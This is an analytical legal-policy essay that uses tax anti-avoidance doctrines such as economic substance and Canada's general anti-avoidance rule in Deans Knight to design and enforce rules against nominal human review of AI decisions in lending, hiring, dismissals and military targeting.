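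The appeals court in her case agreed that people may keep their taxes low. *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) quotes its remark that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". She still lost there and in the Supreme Court. Her wish to save tax didn't count against her, but Congress had meant the rule to cover reorganizations of a business, and she had only transferred some shares by an indirect route.

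British judges reached a similar position in *Ramsay* (1981). A farming company with a taxable gain bought a ready-made scheme involving two loans, one of which rose in value as the other fell. The company claimed that its profit on the loan that rose was tax-exempt and that it could deduct a loss on its shares in the borrower. The House of Lords looked at the scheme as a whole and found no real loss. In *Barclays Mercantile* (2004), the House explained that *Ramsay* had not created a special doctrine for tax. Courts work out what kind of transaction a provision is meant to cover, then look realistically at whether the facts fit.

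The taxpayer won that second case. A finance company had bought a gas pipeline, leased it back to the seller and claimed a tax allowance for the purchase. The tax authority objected that most of the money had gone round in a circle, but the allowance depended only on whether the company had spent money on equipment for its leasing business, which it had.

A court could therefore read "a credit officer must decide" as requiring an officer to use her judgment, much as Europe's data protection authorities read "solely" in the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. It would be harder for a court to read that requirement into a policy that asks only for an officer's signature on each refusal, because an officer who spends ten seconds on a refusal still signs it.

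### Joining the steps of one plan

US courts can also treat the steps of a plan as a single transaction under the step transaction doctrine. They have three tests for when to do so, which give different results for the hiring funnel, in which a manager picks one of the AI system's ten finalists.

Under the binding commitment test, a court treats two steps as one if the taxpayer was already bound to take the second when it took the first. An employer that runs the filter normally isn't bound to take the second step, because it can still reopen the rejected files or cancel the vacancy. A court applying the test would therefore treat the steps as separate.

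Under the end result test, a court joins steps that the taxpayer planned from the start as parts of a single transaction. The employer meant from the start to hire one of the 1,000 applicants, so a court would join the steps. But the same is true of every employer that advertises a job, so the test doesn't distinguish an artificial split from ordinary recruitment.

The mutual interdependence test joins steps if one would have been pointless without the others. A shortlist of ten is useless unless somebody chooses from it, so this test also joins the shortlisting to the final choice. It is narrower than the end result test because it would leave out a tool that has other uses.

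However, joining the steps may not help the rejected applicants. If the filter and the manager's choice are one decision, the employer can say that a person took part in it and software didn't decide alone. A rule triggered by "solely" automated decisions works better if a court separates the rejections from the hire, much as the European court in *SCHUFA* separated the credit score from the bank's refusal. The drafter could solve this by joining only the steps that one applicant went through. For 990 people, those steps were a text extractor, a scoring model and a cutoff, with no person involved.

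### Subtracting the tax

A transaction can have several real steps and still achieve nothing except a lower tax bill. US courts developed the economic substance doctrine to deal with such transactions, and Congress added it to the tax code in 2010 as section 7701(o). Nelson Mullins' *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* sets out the two tests a transaction must pass. It must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it. Federal income tax effects don't count towards either test.

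*Codified Economic Substance* (Hodes and Silva, 2026) describes a 40% penalty on undisclosed transactions that applies even to taxpayers who acted in good faith. Proper disclosure lowers the rate to 20%.

The statute applies only where the doctrine is "relevant", and it leaves courts to decide when that is. Baker McKenzie's *Tax Court holds that relevancy determination is required to apply Section 7701(o)* reports that the US Tax Court requires judges to settle this question before they apply the two tests. In April 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted relevance broadly in a case about the telecommunications company Liberty Global. The company had used a series of steps called Project Soy to exploit a gap between the starting dates of two parts of a 2017 tax law. The deduction at stake was $2.4 billion, according to Proskauer's *In Liberty Global the Tenth Circuit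 Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion*. The court held that the doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer uses the tax code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress didn't intend.

PwC's *US Court of Appeals rules against Liberty Global* explains that the company had conceded that the first three steps of its plan did not meaningfully change its economic position or serve a substantial non-tax purpose. It could therefore argue only that the economic substance doctrine didn't apply. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that the court decided whether the doctrine was relevant by looking at the plan as an integrated whole, even if some of its steps were basic business transactions.

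For an AI limit, the equivalent test would be whether the arrangement would still make sense without the limit. The ten-second officer costs the lender wages, delays each loan and changes almost no results. Nobody would employ her without the limit, so her review has no substance. The test works less well when the lender moves its scoring to an outside bureau. The bureau may be cheaper and more accurate whether or not a limit exists, so the lender has a substantial business reason to use it even if it also wanted to escape the limit.

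### General anti-avoidance rules

Canada's history shows why a legislature might want a general provision in addition to specific rules. Taxpayers found gaps, Parliament closed them with detailed rules, and the new rules had gaps of their own. Corporate tax revenue in 1985–86 was C$1.2 billion below the first forecasts. The Supreme Court of Canada, citing a 1988 article, attributes this largely to the unexpected use of past losses. In 1988, Parliament enacted a general anti-avoidance rule, which denies the benefit of arrangements that satisfy a law's words but defeat its purpose.

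EU countries have had to apply a similar rule to company tax since 2019, under Article 6 of the Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive. They must ignore an arrangement if one of its main purposes was a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law and the arrangement isn't genuine. An arrangement isn't genuine if it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. This second condition would work badly in a limit on AI, because faster and cheaper decisions are a valid commercial reason for almost anything a company does with AI.

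The UK's rule dates from 2013 and uses a "double reasonableness" test. The rule applies only if a judge finds that nobody could reasonably think the arrangement was a reasonable thing to do, so it doesn't cover arrangements that sensible people disagree about.

HMRC must also get an opinion from an advisory panel of people outside the tax authority before it can use the rule. The opinion isn't binding, but a court must take it into account.

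### Control without a majority of the votes

Of the general anti-avoidance rules, Canada's bears most closely on AI because of how the country's highest court applied it in *Deans Knight*. The case began with Forbes Medi-Tech, a struggling drug research company with about C$90 million in unused losses and tax credits. By November 2007, it had six months of cash left. A Canadian company can deduct old losses from its profits for up to 20 years, but if someone acquires control of it, it can do so only if it continues the same or a similar business. Courts had long read "control" as legal control, which generally means owning enough voting shares to elect most of the board.

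Forbes had no profits to deduct its losses from, but an owner with a profitable business would pay for them. Its finance chief told the board they might fetch 4 to 4.5 cents on the dollar. Matco, a venture capital firm, found a way to use them without acquiring legal control. Forbes moved its assets and debts into a new parent company, Newco, leaving a shell that held only the tax losses. Matco paid about C$3 million for a debenture, a loan it could convert into 79% of the shell's equity but only 35% of its votes. Newco kept the other 65% of the votes.

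Newco could do very little with its majority. Under the contract, the shell needed Matco's consent to issue shares, pay dividends, borrow money or sign contracts. The shell could only examine and pursue the business that Matco would propose. Newco could refuse the proposal, but it would then lose Matco's guarantee of C$800,000. Matco's managing director bought 100 shares through a holding company that didn't sign the contract. If every shareholder had signed, the contract could have given Matco legal control, so the purchase removed that risk.

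Matco proposed an investment business. In March 2009 the shell, by then called Deans Knight, raised over C$100 million from the public. It deducted nearly C$65 million of the old losses and credits over four tax years.

Both sides accepted that nobody had acquired control within the meaning of the statute. The case therefore depended on the general rule, under which a court asks three questions. Was there a tax benefit? Was the transaction primarily meant to obtain it? And was it abusive? The taxpayer has to disprove the first two points, while the government has to prove abuse, which must be clear. (Since 2024, it has been enough for the second question that tax was one of the main purposes.)

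The Tax Court found no abuse because it believed that Deans Knight had acted freely. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed by seven votes to one. Justice Rowe, for the majority, distinguished the rule's purpose from the test Parliament had chosen to carry it out. The purpose was to stop outsiders from acquiring a company to use its losses for a different business and new shareholders. The test, legal control, was clear for most companies but only "a rough proxy" for what Parliament wanted to prevent. Matco had obtained the "functional equivalent" of control by contract, and Newco's freedom to refuse was illusory because a company that needed the money could hardly turn it down.

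Rowe stressed that he wasn't replacing the legal test. Share ownership still decides who controls a company in ordinary cases, and falling short of legal control isn't abusive by itself. For example, a lender that rescues a company may gain considerable influence over it while its shareholders and directors stay largely the same.

Justice Côté, dissenting, thought Parliament had meant exactly what it wrote. Parliament had used a wider test of control in fact elsewhere in the same Act, so it knew how to cover influence by contract and had chosen not to here. She objected that functional equivalence "has no known boundaries". She also relied on evidence the Tax Court had believed, including testimony that Newco thought it was free to refuse Matco's later offer for its shares. Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023) announced on the day of the ruling that it would forfeit about C$21.6 million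 in tax it had paid in advance.

The lender's officer is in much the same position as Newco:

| | *Deans Knight* | The lender |
|---|---|---|
| Formal power | Newco holds 65% of the votes | The officer can refuse any loan |
| What she or it may consider | Only the business that Matco proposes | In two minutes, little except the score |
| Cost of saying no | Losing a guaranteed C$800,000 | Fifteen minutes, written reasons and a manager's approval |
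| What settles the outcome | Matco's contract | The model's recommendation |

Other legal tests look beyond who signed, but *Deans Knight* is the nearest parallel to AI that has authority in practice without having it formally. The OECD's Article 5(5) covers agents who prepare contracts for others to sign because its drafters rewrote it to include them. The Canadian rule still covered only formal control, which Matco had avoided acquiring. A limit on AI could work the same way, with software's formal power to decide as the clear trigger in ordinary cases and a general rule for arrangements designed to avoid that trigger.

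The tax parallel is weaker on evidence. Matco needed enforceable rights, so it wrote its restrictions into a contract that a court could read. A lender can use workloads and screen design to get the same obedience from its officers, without writing down that they should agree with the AI. The general anti-avoidance rule also requires a purpose of avoidance, so it would not cover a lender whose officers gradually stopped reading files.

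### A general clause for a delegation limit

A drafter could adapt the Canadian rule for the lender's policy:

> This limit still applies to a decision made under an arrangement if (1) the limit would have applied without the arrangement; (2) avoiding the limit was one of the arrangement's main purposes; and (3) the arrangement clearly defeats the limit's purpose, which is to have a person with the applicant's file and the time to read it judge whether to lend.

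As in Canada, the organization would have to disprove the second point, and the regulator would have to prove the third. If all three held, the limit would apply as though the arrangement didn't exist.

Suppose the lender's software used to decide every loan alone. When the policy takes effect, the lender appoints three retired bankers as part-time credit officers with full authority over every loan. They see a one-page summary that the model writes, and they need the lender's written consent to see anything else. Their contract doesn't require them to agree with the model, but they lose their fee for the week if they reject more than 2% of its recommendations.

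Without the bankers, software would decide alone, so the limit would apply. The bankers add cost and delay but change almost no results, so the lender will find it hard to name another main purpose for hiring them. None of them has the applicant's file. The clause therefore applies, and the lender has broken its policy. The regulator wouldn't need the clause here if the policy already defined meaningful human involvement, but would still need it for a design that met the definition in a way the drafter didn't expect.

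Suppose instead the lender stops offering loans above £500 and lets software decide the smaller ones. Its managers write in an email that they are doing this to avoid paying for officers. The email satisfies the second condition, but the third is not met, because the lender has given up the business that the limit covers and the policy deliberately leaves small loans to software. Canadian taxpayers may likewise choose a transaction purely to save tax, provided it doesn't defeat the purpose of the law.

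A small change would make the second redesign abusive. If the lender's app invited each borrower to take another £500 on each of the next few mornings, software would again be deciding what are in effect loans of £2,000.

### Uncertainty and the officials who use it

The main complaint about general rules is that people can't tell in advance what they forbid. In August 2026, the full Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the Liberty Global case. Judge Eid dissented, although she accepted that the company had set out to exploit a loophole (Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026)). Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026) quotes her objection that the court's test "gives too much deference to courts and the government". Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine* also finds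 that the original ruling offers little meaningful guidance.

Justice Rowe's answer was that Canada's rule affects few transactions, mostly by sophisticated parties who take professional advice. The share prospectus for Deans Knight had warned investors that the tax authority might successfully challenge the losses. This answer fits a bank that redesigns its lending process with a team of lawyers, but it fits much less well for a bakery with twelve employees that only bought a popular hiring tool and used the default settings.

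Advance rulings would help with part of this. An organization describes a planned redesign, and the regulator says in writing whether it would apply the general clause. In Canada, the government also learned from ruling requests which schemes advisers were working on. But the regulator needs staff to answer requests, and an AI system may change several times before the answer arrives. A ruling would last longer if it were based on how people work, such as how much time they have for each file and what happens when they disagree. It would lapse if those facts changed.

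A vague rule also gives officials a threat to use in negotiations. The IRS once restricted when its examiners could invoke the economic substance doctrine. Hani and Tebbs report that it has since relaxed those restrictions, and Crowell's *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS 10th Circ. Win* says that examiners began raising the doctrine more often without clear guidance on when it was relevant. A company facing a possible 40% penalty might settle a case it would have won. An independent panel like the UK's would make the threat harder to use, because the regulator would have to persuade outsiders before invoking the clause.

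However, a panel for AI limits should probably not adopt the double reasonableness test. Tax advisers can compare a scheme with decades of accepted practice, but organizations are still working out how to review AI recommendations properly. If most lenders approve recommendations after ten seconds, someone could reasonably claim that ten seconds is a reasonable review, and a bad practice would be protected because it is common. UK law partly addresses this by counting established practice in the taxpayer's favor if HMRC had accepted it, and a regulator of AI decisions could insist on the same condition.

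### Chilled redesigns and safe harbors

Fear of a general rule could also stop useful changes. Suppose a hospital wants its discharge tool to handle routine paperwork so that doctors can spend more time with patients. Its lawyers might advise against this if a regulator could later call the change an arrangement to reduce human involvement.

One remedy is to keep the consequence mild. Under the Canadian rule as it stood in *Deans Knight*, the company lost its deductions, which put it roughly where it would have been without the scheme. An AI clause could likewise require a hospital that loses to treat its discharges as automated from then on, with a fine only if it hid the change. The lower US penalty for disclosed transactions similarly encourages openness.

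Safe harbors give more certainty. The regulator could promise not to use the clause against an organization whose reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's, or catch at least 80% of planted errors in a test run by an outsider. But a safe harbor is itself a specific rule, and Canada adopted a general rule because taxpayers kept finding ways around specific ones. If the safe harbor required only two minutes of review per file, lenders would give officers only two minutes. A safe harbor based on results is harder to exploit, though it favors large organizations that can afford the tests.

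### Limits without a stated purpose

These procedures help only if someone knows what the limit is for. The judges in *Deans Knight* had half a century of records. A senator had explained in 1958 that it would otherwise be "quite easy to purchase companies that have incurred losses" and use the losses. In 1963, the finance minister told Parliament that he wanted to stop people from trafficking in the shares of such companies. York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023) concludes that the general rule will probably apply whenever a taxpayer achieves the functional equivalent of what a provision aims to prevent. A court needs to know that aim to decide what is equivalent.

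Limits on AI often have several possible aims, and the ten-second click may defeat one but not another. The result under the general clause would then depend on which aim a court chose. The drafter can avoid this by stating the purpose in the limit itself, as the lender's clause does. That is easy for a company writing its own policy but harder for a legislature, which may have passed the limit only because its members never had to agree on its purpose.

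The record may also show that the drafters left a gap on purpose. In 2021, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to apply the general anti-avoidance rule to investors who had used Luxembourg to avoid Canadian tax, because Canada had knowingly left that option open in a treaty to attract investment. California's privacy agency similarly removed technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions from its draft rules after businesses objected. If California had a general anti-avoidance clause, an employer whose managers read every file but lean heavily on an AI score could cite that deletion in its defense. A court would probably accept the argument, since the agency had considered covering such employers and decided not to. The argument would be much weaker for an employer whose managers only pretend to read the files, because the agency kept its requirement that a reviewer analyze the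 output and other relevant information.

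## Enforcing a limit against evasion

A general clause is useful only once a regulator has learned of an arrangement and collected enough evidence to judge it. In the case of the warehouse packer whose scanner recorded forty idle minutes, the employer complies with California's SB 947 if a supervisor opens the scanner log and confirms the idle time, but the packer suspects that nobody opened it.

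### From one complaint to the employer's records

The packer's only evidence is that his dismissal letter arrived two minutes after his shift ended and that two former colleagues received letters with the same wording. The employer says that a supervisor decides every dismissal and that the software only advises. A regulator's first sign of evasion will often be this weak, because the people affected see only the result. Many won't complain at all. In a Dutch survey that PPC Land cites, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

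One letter can't reveal a habit, so the regulator needs the employer's records. It should first order the employer to stop deleting them. It can then ask for five kinds of record, shown here with invented results for a year in which the employer dismissed 500 people:

| Record | What it can show | What the regulator finds |
|---|---|---|
| Model logs | What the system recommended, and when | The system recommended all 500 dismissals |
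| Decision times | What the supervisor opened, and for how long | Supervisors opened the scanner log in 20 cases and spent about 11 seconds on each of the others |
| Override reasons | Why supervisors rejected a recommendation | Two rejections, both after a union official telephoned |
| Staff targets | Whether disagreeing costs the supervisor anything | Supervisors must close each case before the shift ends |
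| Vendor contract | What the employer thought it was buying | The vendor promised to cut the time spent on dismissals by 95% |

The vendor may hold its own copy of the logs, so the regulator can compare the two copies. It makes sense to do this before interviewing the supervisors, so that the regulator can check their accounts against the logs. If the logs are ambiguous, the regulator can plant errors to test whether the supervisors notice bad recommendations.

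These measures work only if records exist. Colorado requires developers and users of covered systems to keep compliance records for at least three years, according to Legal 500. Putting the burden of proof on employers can also give them a reason to keep records. Under SB 947, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system. According to National Law Review's *Four New California Laws Reshape the Rules for Workplace AI*, a tool bought for scheduling or security comes under the Act once its scores inform a dismissal, so the employer can't object that its scanners only measure productivity.

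Here the employer can't prove a review in 480 of the 500 cases, so at $500 each it owes $240,000. The total depends on what counts as one violation, and it could be higher if the regulator treats a missing notice to the worker as separate from a missing review. CDF Labor Law (2026), writing shortly before the governor signed the bill, expected that the state's Labor Commissioner could also seek remedies such as reinstatement, which would matter more to the packer than a fine paid to the state.

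### When evasion pays

Suppose a genuine review would have cost this employer $40 a case. By skipping 480 reviews it saved $19,200, far less than the fine. But it had to pay the fine only because someone caught it. If a review costs *c* and the penalty for skipping it is *F*, evasion pays whenever the chance of being caught and fined is below

*c* / *F* = $40 / $500 = 8%.

An agency that handles complaints one by one could easily fall short of 8%. If one in ten dismissed workers complains, and the agency investigates a third of the complaints and proves half of those, the employer's chance of a fine for any one dismissal is about 1.7%. The expected fine is then about $8, and the actual fine would have to be $2,400 to make a $40 review worthwhile.

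The agency could do better by asking for the whole year's logs as soon as one complaint looks serious. About 48 of the 480 workers would complain, and only one of those complaints has to succeed for the agency to find all the other cases. Keeping records for longer has a similar effect. If the agency can look back three years, each dismissal could be caught in any of three annual rounds of inspections, so inspecting about 2.7% a year would be enough to reach 8%.

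The calculation also leaves out what the dismissed workers lost. SB 947 gives them no claim for lost wages or emotional distress, according to a commentary in National Law Review. They can sue under the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees recover civil penalties on California's behalf, but the penalty is still $500 per violation. Courts can add punitive damages and legal costs, so an employer whose conduct is bad enough may have to pay more than the 8% calculation includes.

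A claim for lost wages could change the employer's decision even if the agency did nothing. Suppose a proper review would have caught mistakes in 24 of the 480 dismissals, each of those workers lost $10,000, and six of them sued and won. The employer would pay $60,000, or $125 for each review it skipped. An earlier version of SB 947 let workers and their representatives sue in their own right, according to Mondaq's *Can AI Fire Your Employees?*. A federal bill, the No Robot Bosses Act, would allow damages of up to $20,000 per violation, or $40,000 if the violation was willful or repeated. At $20,000, the break-even chance for a $40 review falls to 0.2%, though the bill is unlikely to advance, according to National Law Review.

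### Fines based on turnover and the Uber case

The GDPR instead allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. If the warehouse company had a turnover of $200 million, it would risk $8 million to save $19,200, and evasion would pay only if the chance of a maximum fine were below 0.24%. A percentage alone would do little to deter a small company that makes many decisions. A scoring vendor with a turnover of $2 million and a million applicants a year would face at most $80,000, or eight cents an applicant. The GDPR addresses this by allowing fines of up to €20 million if that is higher.

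In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts and failing to inform drivers properly. This is the largest fine so far for automated decisions. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that it would be the second-largest fine ever under the GDPR. It is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, less than half the maximum.

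The case began when 171 drivers in France took their complaints to a human rights organization, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which filed a collective complaint with the French authority, CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions: UBER fined nearly EUR 825 million* (2026), the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" both when Uber's software suspected fraud and when customers gave a driver low ratings. Suspected fraud led to a temporary suspension, while low ratings could lead to a permanent one.

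Uber, however, says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that a person reviewed those accounts before it closed any of them permanently. It denies ever automating a permanent deactivation, including for low ratings. It has appealed, and calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber's own logs should be able to settle the disagreement over permanent closures, if they record which employee closed each account and what that employee had looked at.

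The 126 deactivated accounts show how differently the two kinds of penalty work. At the invented price of $40 each, reviewing the accounts would have cost Uber about $5,000. A penalty of $500 per account would have come to $63,000, which a company of that size would barely notice. But the 126 accounts cover only one year and one reason for deactivation. They exclude all suspensions for suspected fraud, and the Dutch authority hasn't published a total, so it is hard to judge whether the fine is out of proportion to the harm.

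The fine gives little indication of how the authority would treat a reviewer who clicks after ten seconds, because the authority found that Uber had no reviewer at all. That is easier to prove than an empty review. Even so, the fine came six years after the complaint, and the appeal could take several more. Delay weakens any penalty, because a company that earns 7% a year on its money has to set aside only $333 today to pay a $500 fine in six years. The break-even chance therefore rises from 8% to 12%. The company may also never pay. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

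The authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 for other breaches, based on the same complaint, and Uber is contesting both fines. The drivers get none of this money. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### The order that holds back Colorado

A court challenge can also prevent a regulator from acting, even when there is a law, a penalty and a suspected violator. Colorado's original AI law allowed penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it. In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law on four constitutional grounds, including that it compelled speech and was too vague (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

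On 27 April, a federal magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing the law, without finding anything wrong with it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction (2)* (2026) explains that xAI, the Justice Department and the attorney general had jointly asked for the pause because Colorado's legislators might soon replace the law. They replaced it in May. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* describes the new version as narrower and based on giving people notice, whereas the old one also required impact assessments and detailed reports to the attorney general.

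The order also covers the new law, and it permanently bars the attorney general from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the court rejects the request on 1 March, a lender that ignored the law until 15 March would never owe the attorney general a penalty for those ten weeks. The attorney general's penalties, whatever their size, would therefore not deter violations during that period.

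Colorado adopted its final rules in November, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The adoption gives xAI 28 days to ask for the injunction. xAI may decide not to, because the new law drops much of what it objected to, though it could still challenge the remaining notices as compelled speech. If xAI doesn't file, no ruling will start the 14 days, and the parties would presumably have to ask the court to lift the order.

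The lender has reasons to comply in the meantime. The order suspends enforcement but not the law itself, so the lender is still legally required to keep its records. IRMI, an insurance research publisher, notes that the law leaves other remedies intact, including those under Colorado's anti-discrimination act. An applicant whom the software rejected because of her race could still sue.

### What enforcement costs an honest firm

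Agencies rarely have enough staff to inspect everyone, so lawmakers often make companies, their employees or the people affected do some of the enforcement. Each approach also burdens firms that aren't evading the limit.

| Design | What it adds | Burden on an honest firm | How an evader could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption against the organization | The firm has to explain its own records | Writing down reasons for every decision | Invent the reasons |
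| Mandatory register | A list of whom to inspect | A short entry for each tool, kept up to date | Leave a tool out |
| Outside audit | A test the firm doesn't run itself | A fee, and staff time to prepare cases | Choose a lenient auditor |
| Protected whistleblowers | Evidence of pressure that logs don't record | Answering mistaken accusations | Let few people see the whole process |
| Private claims | Enforcement that doesn't depend on an agency's budget | Defending or settling weak claims | Settle with the few who sue |

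Complying with a presumption takes about the same time for each decision. If a supervisor needs five minutes to write down why she confirmed a dismissal, 500 dismissals take about 42 hours a year. An audit costs roughly the same however many decisions a firm makes, so small firms pay much more per decision. A $10,000 audit adds $20 to each dismissal at the warehouse company, but $500 at a company that dismisses twenty people a year. A legislature could exempt small firms from audits, or require audits of only a few of them, chosen at random.

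Audits also have an incentive problem, because the firm being audited normally pays the auditor. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* mentions that California has created a registry of AI auditors. A registry lets a regulator remove an auditor who approves everything, but it would help more if the regulator also assigned auditors to firms.

Businesses object to paperwork for harmless tools, even though registers look like the cheapest option. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, he criticized "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". His complaint was about notices to workers, but a register that listed every spreadsheet would invite the same one. Short deadlines are a burden too. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups asked Colorado to reconsider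 its draft rules, partly because companies had so little time to prepare and partly because the rules might conflict with existing laws.

Whistleblowers are almost no burden to an honest firm unless somebody makes a mistaken accusation, and they can supply information that logs don't contain. Most of what the public knows about how staff reviewed claims at Cigna and naviHealth came from former employees and internal documents. SB 947 forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who alleges a violation or cooperates with an investigation, which should protect both the packer and a supervisor who reports her own ten-second approvals. But the supervisor may still keep quiet because her name is on all the dismissals. A law that punished her for signing them would discourage the best witness from coming forward. It would be better to fine the employer and promise her that she won't be punished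 for what she reports.

Private claims work best when each person has lost a lot. A dismissed packer may sue over $10,000, but few people would hire a lawyer over a refused £500 loan. For small losses, somebody has to combine the claims, as PersonalData.io plans to do for the drivers. Private claims also burden honest employers, who may have to pay legal fees even when they win. If a lawyer charges $15,000 to defend a dismissal, an employer with excellent records may still pay $5,000 to settle a weak claim.

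For the warehouse company, a duty to keep records and a presumption should probably come first. Together they take an honest employer a few minutes a case, and they make whistleblowers and private claims more effective by providing records to cite. The presumption should lead first to questions and corrected decisions, with heavy fines only after the employer has had a chance to explain. Otherwise, employers could be punished for a suspicious pattern alone, as bank customers were when US tax agents seized their accounts based only on the pattern of their deposits.

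### Armed forces and treaties

SB 947 applies to public employers too, so one California agency may have to enforce it against another. Courts and the press can at least watch that enforcement, but outsiders have far less access to a state's armed forces.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained that the right level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control. One reason is that a ship's defenses may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, whereas planners can spend days choosing a building to bomb. But the department that has to obey the standard also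 decides what it means. Its senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before use, and the Deputy Secretary can waive that review if the military need is urgent.

Accounts differ on how much human judgment the Israeli army exercised when using its Lavender system. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts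 had to examine each target independently.

On both accounts, people approved the strikes. The accounts differ on what those people did before approving them, and another state has little means of finding out. It can photograph a destroyed house from a satellite, and may learn who died there and what kind of bomb hit it, but it can't see how long an officer looked at the file. Counting strikes would help little, because if there were 100 in a day, one officer could have approved them all in 33 minutes, at 20 seconds each, or thirteen officers could have divided them up and spent about an hour on each. The army's logs and duty rosters would show which happened, but the army controls both. The public learned about the 20 seconds from officers who talked to a journalist.

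A treaty can fail even when everyone can see the facts. The Montreux Convention of 1936 governs the passage of warships through the Turkish Straits, between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. It lets Black Sea states send very large warships through, but its definition of these ships excludes aircraft carriers. The Soviet Union's Kiev-class ships, built on the Black Sea, displaced over 40,000 tons and carried jets and helicopters, but the Soviet navy called them cruisers. Turkey, which controls passage, let the *Kiev* through in July 1976.

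The label wasn't absurd, because the Convention counts a ship as a carrier only if it was designed or adapted "primarily" to carry and operate aircraft, and a flight deck alone isn't enough. The *Kiev* also had heavy anti-ship missiles, which American carriers didn't. Another state could measure the deck and count the aircraft and missile launchers, but it couldn't observe which purpose the designers considered primary. Even with more evidence, Turkey might not have challenged the label. It had good reason to avoid a quarrel with a powerful neighbor over the label, and no court could easily have forced it to act.

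A treaty on AI targeting would need to rely on facts that states can check as easily as the length of a flight deck. Inspectors might confirm that a weapon can't fire without a signal from an operator, but its owner could change the software after they left. States could also agree that each army will log who approved each strike, when, and what that person had viewed first, and give the other side a cryptographic fingerprint of the log every day. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the log's contents, but if the army had to disclose the log after a disputed strike, the other side could detect any change made after it received the fingerprint. It could also compare the number of entries with the number of strikes it had counted by satellite, which would expose the most obvious omissions. It still couldn't tell whether the officer named in an entry had read the file or only opened it.
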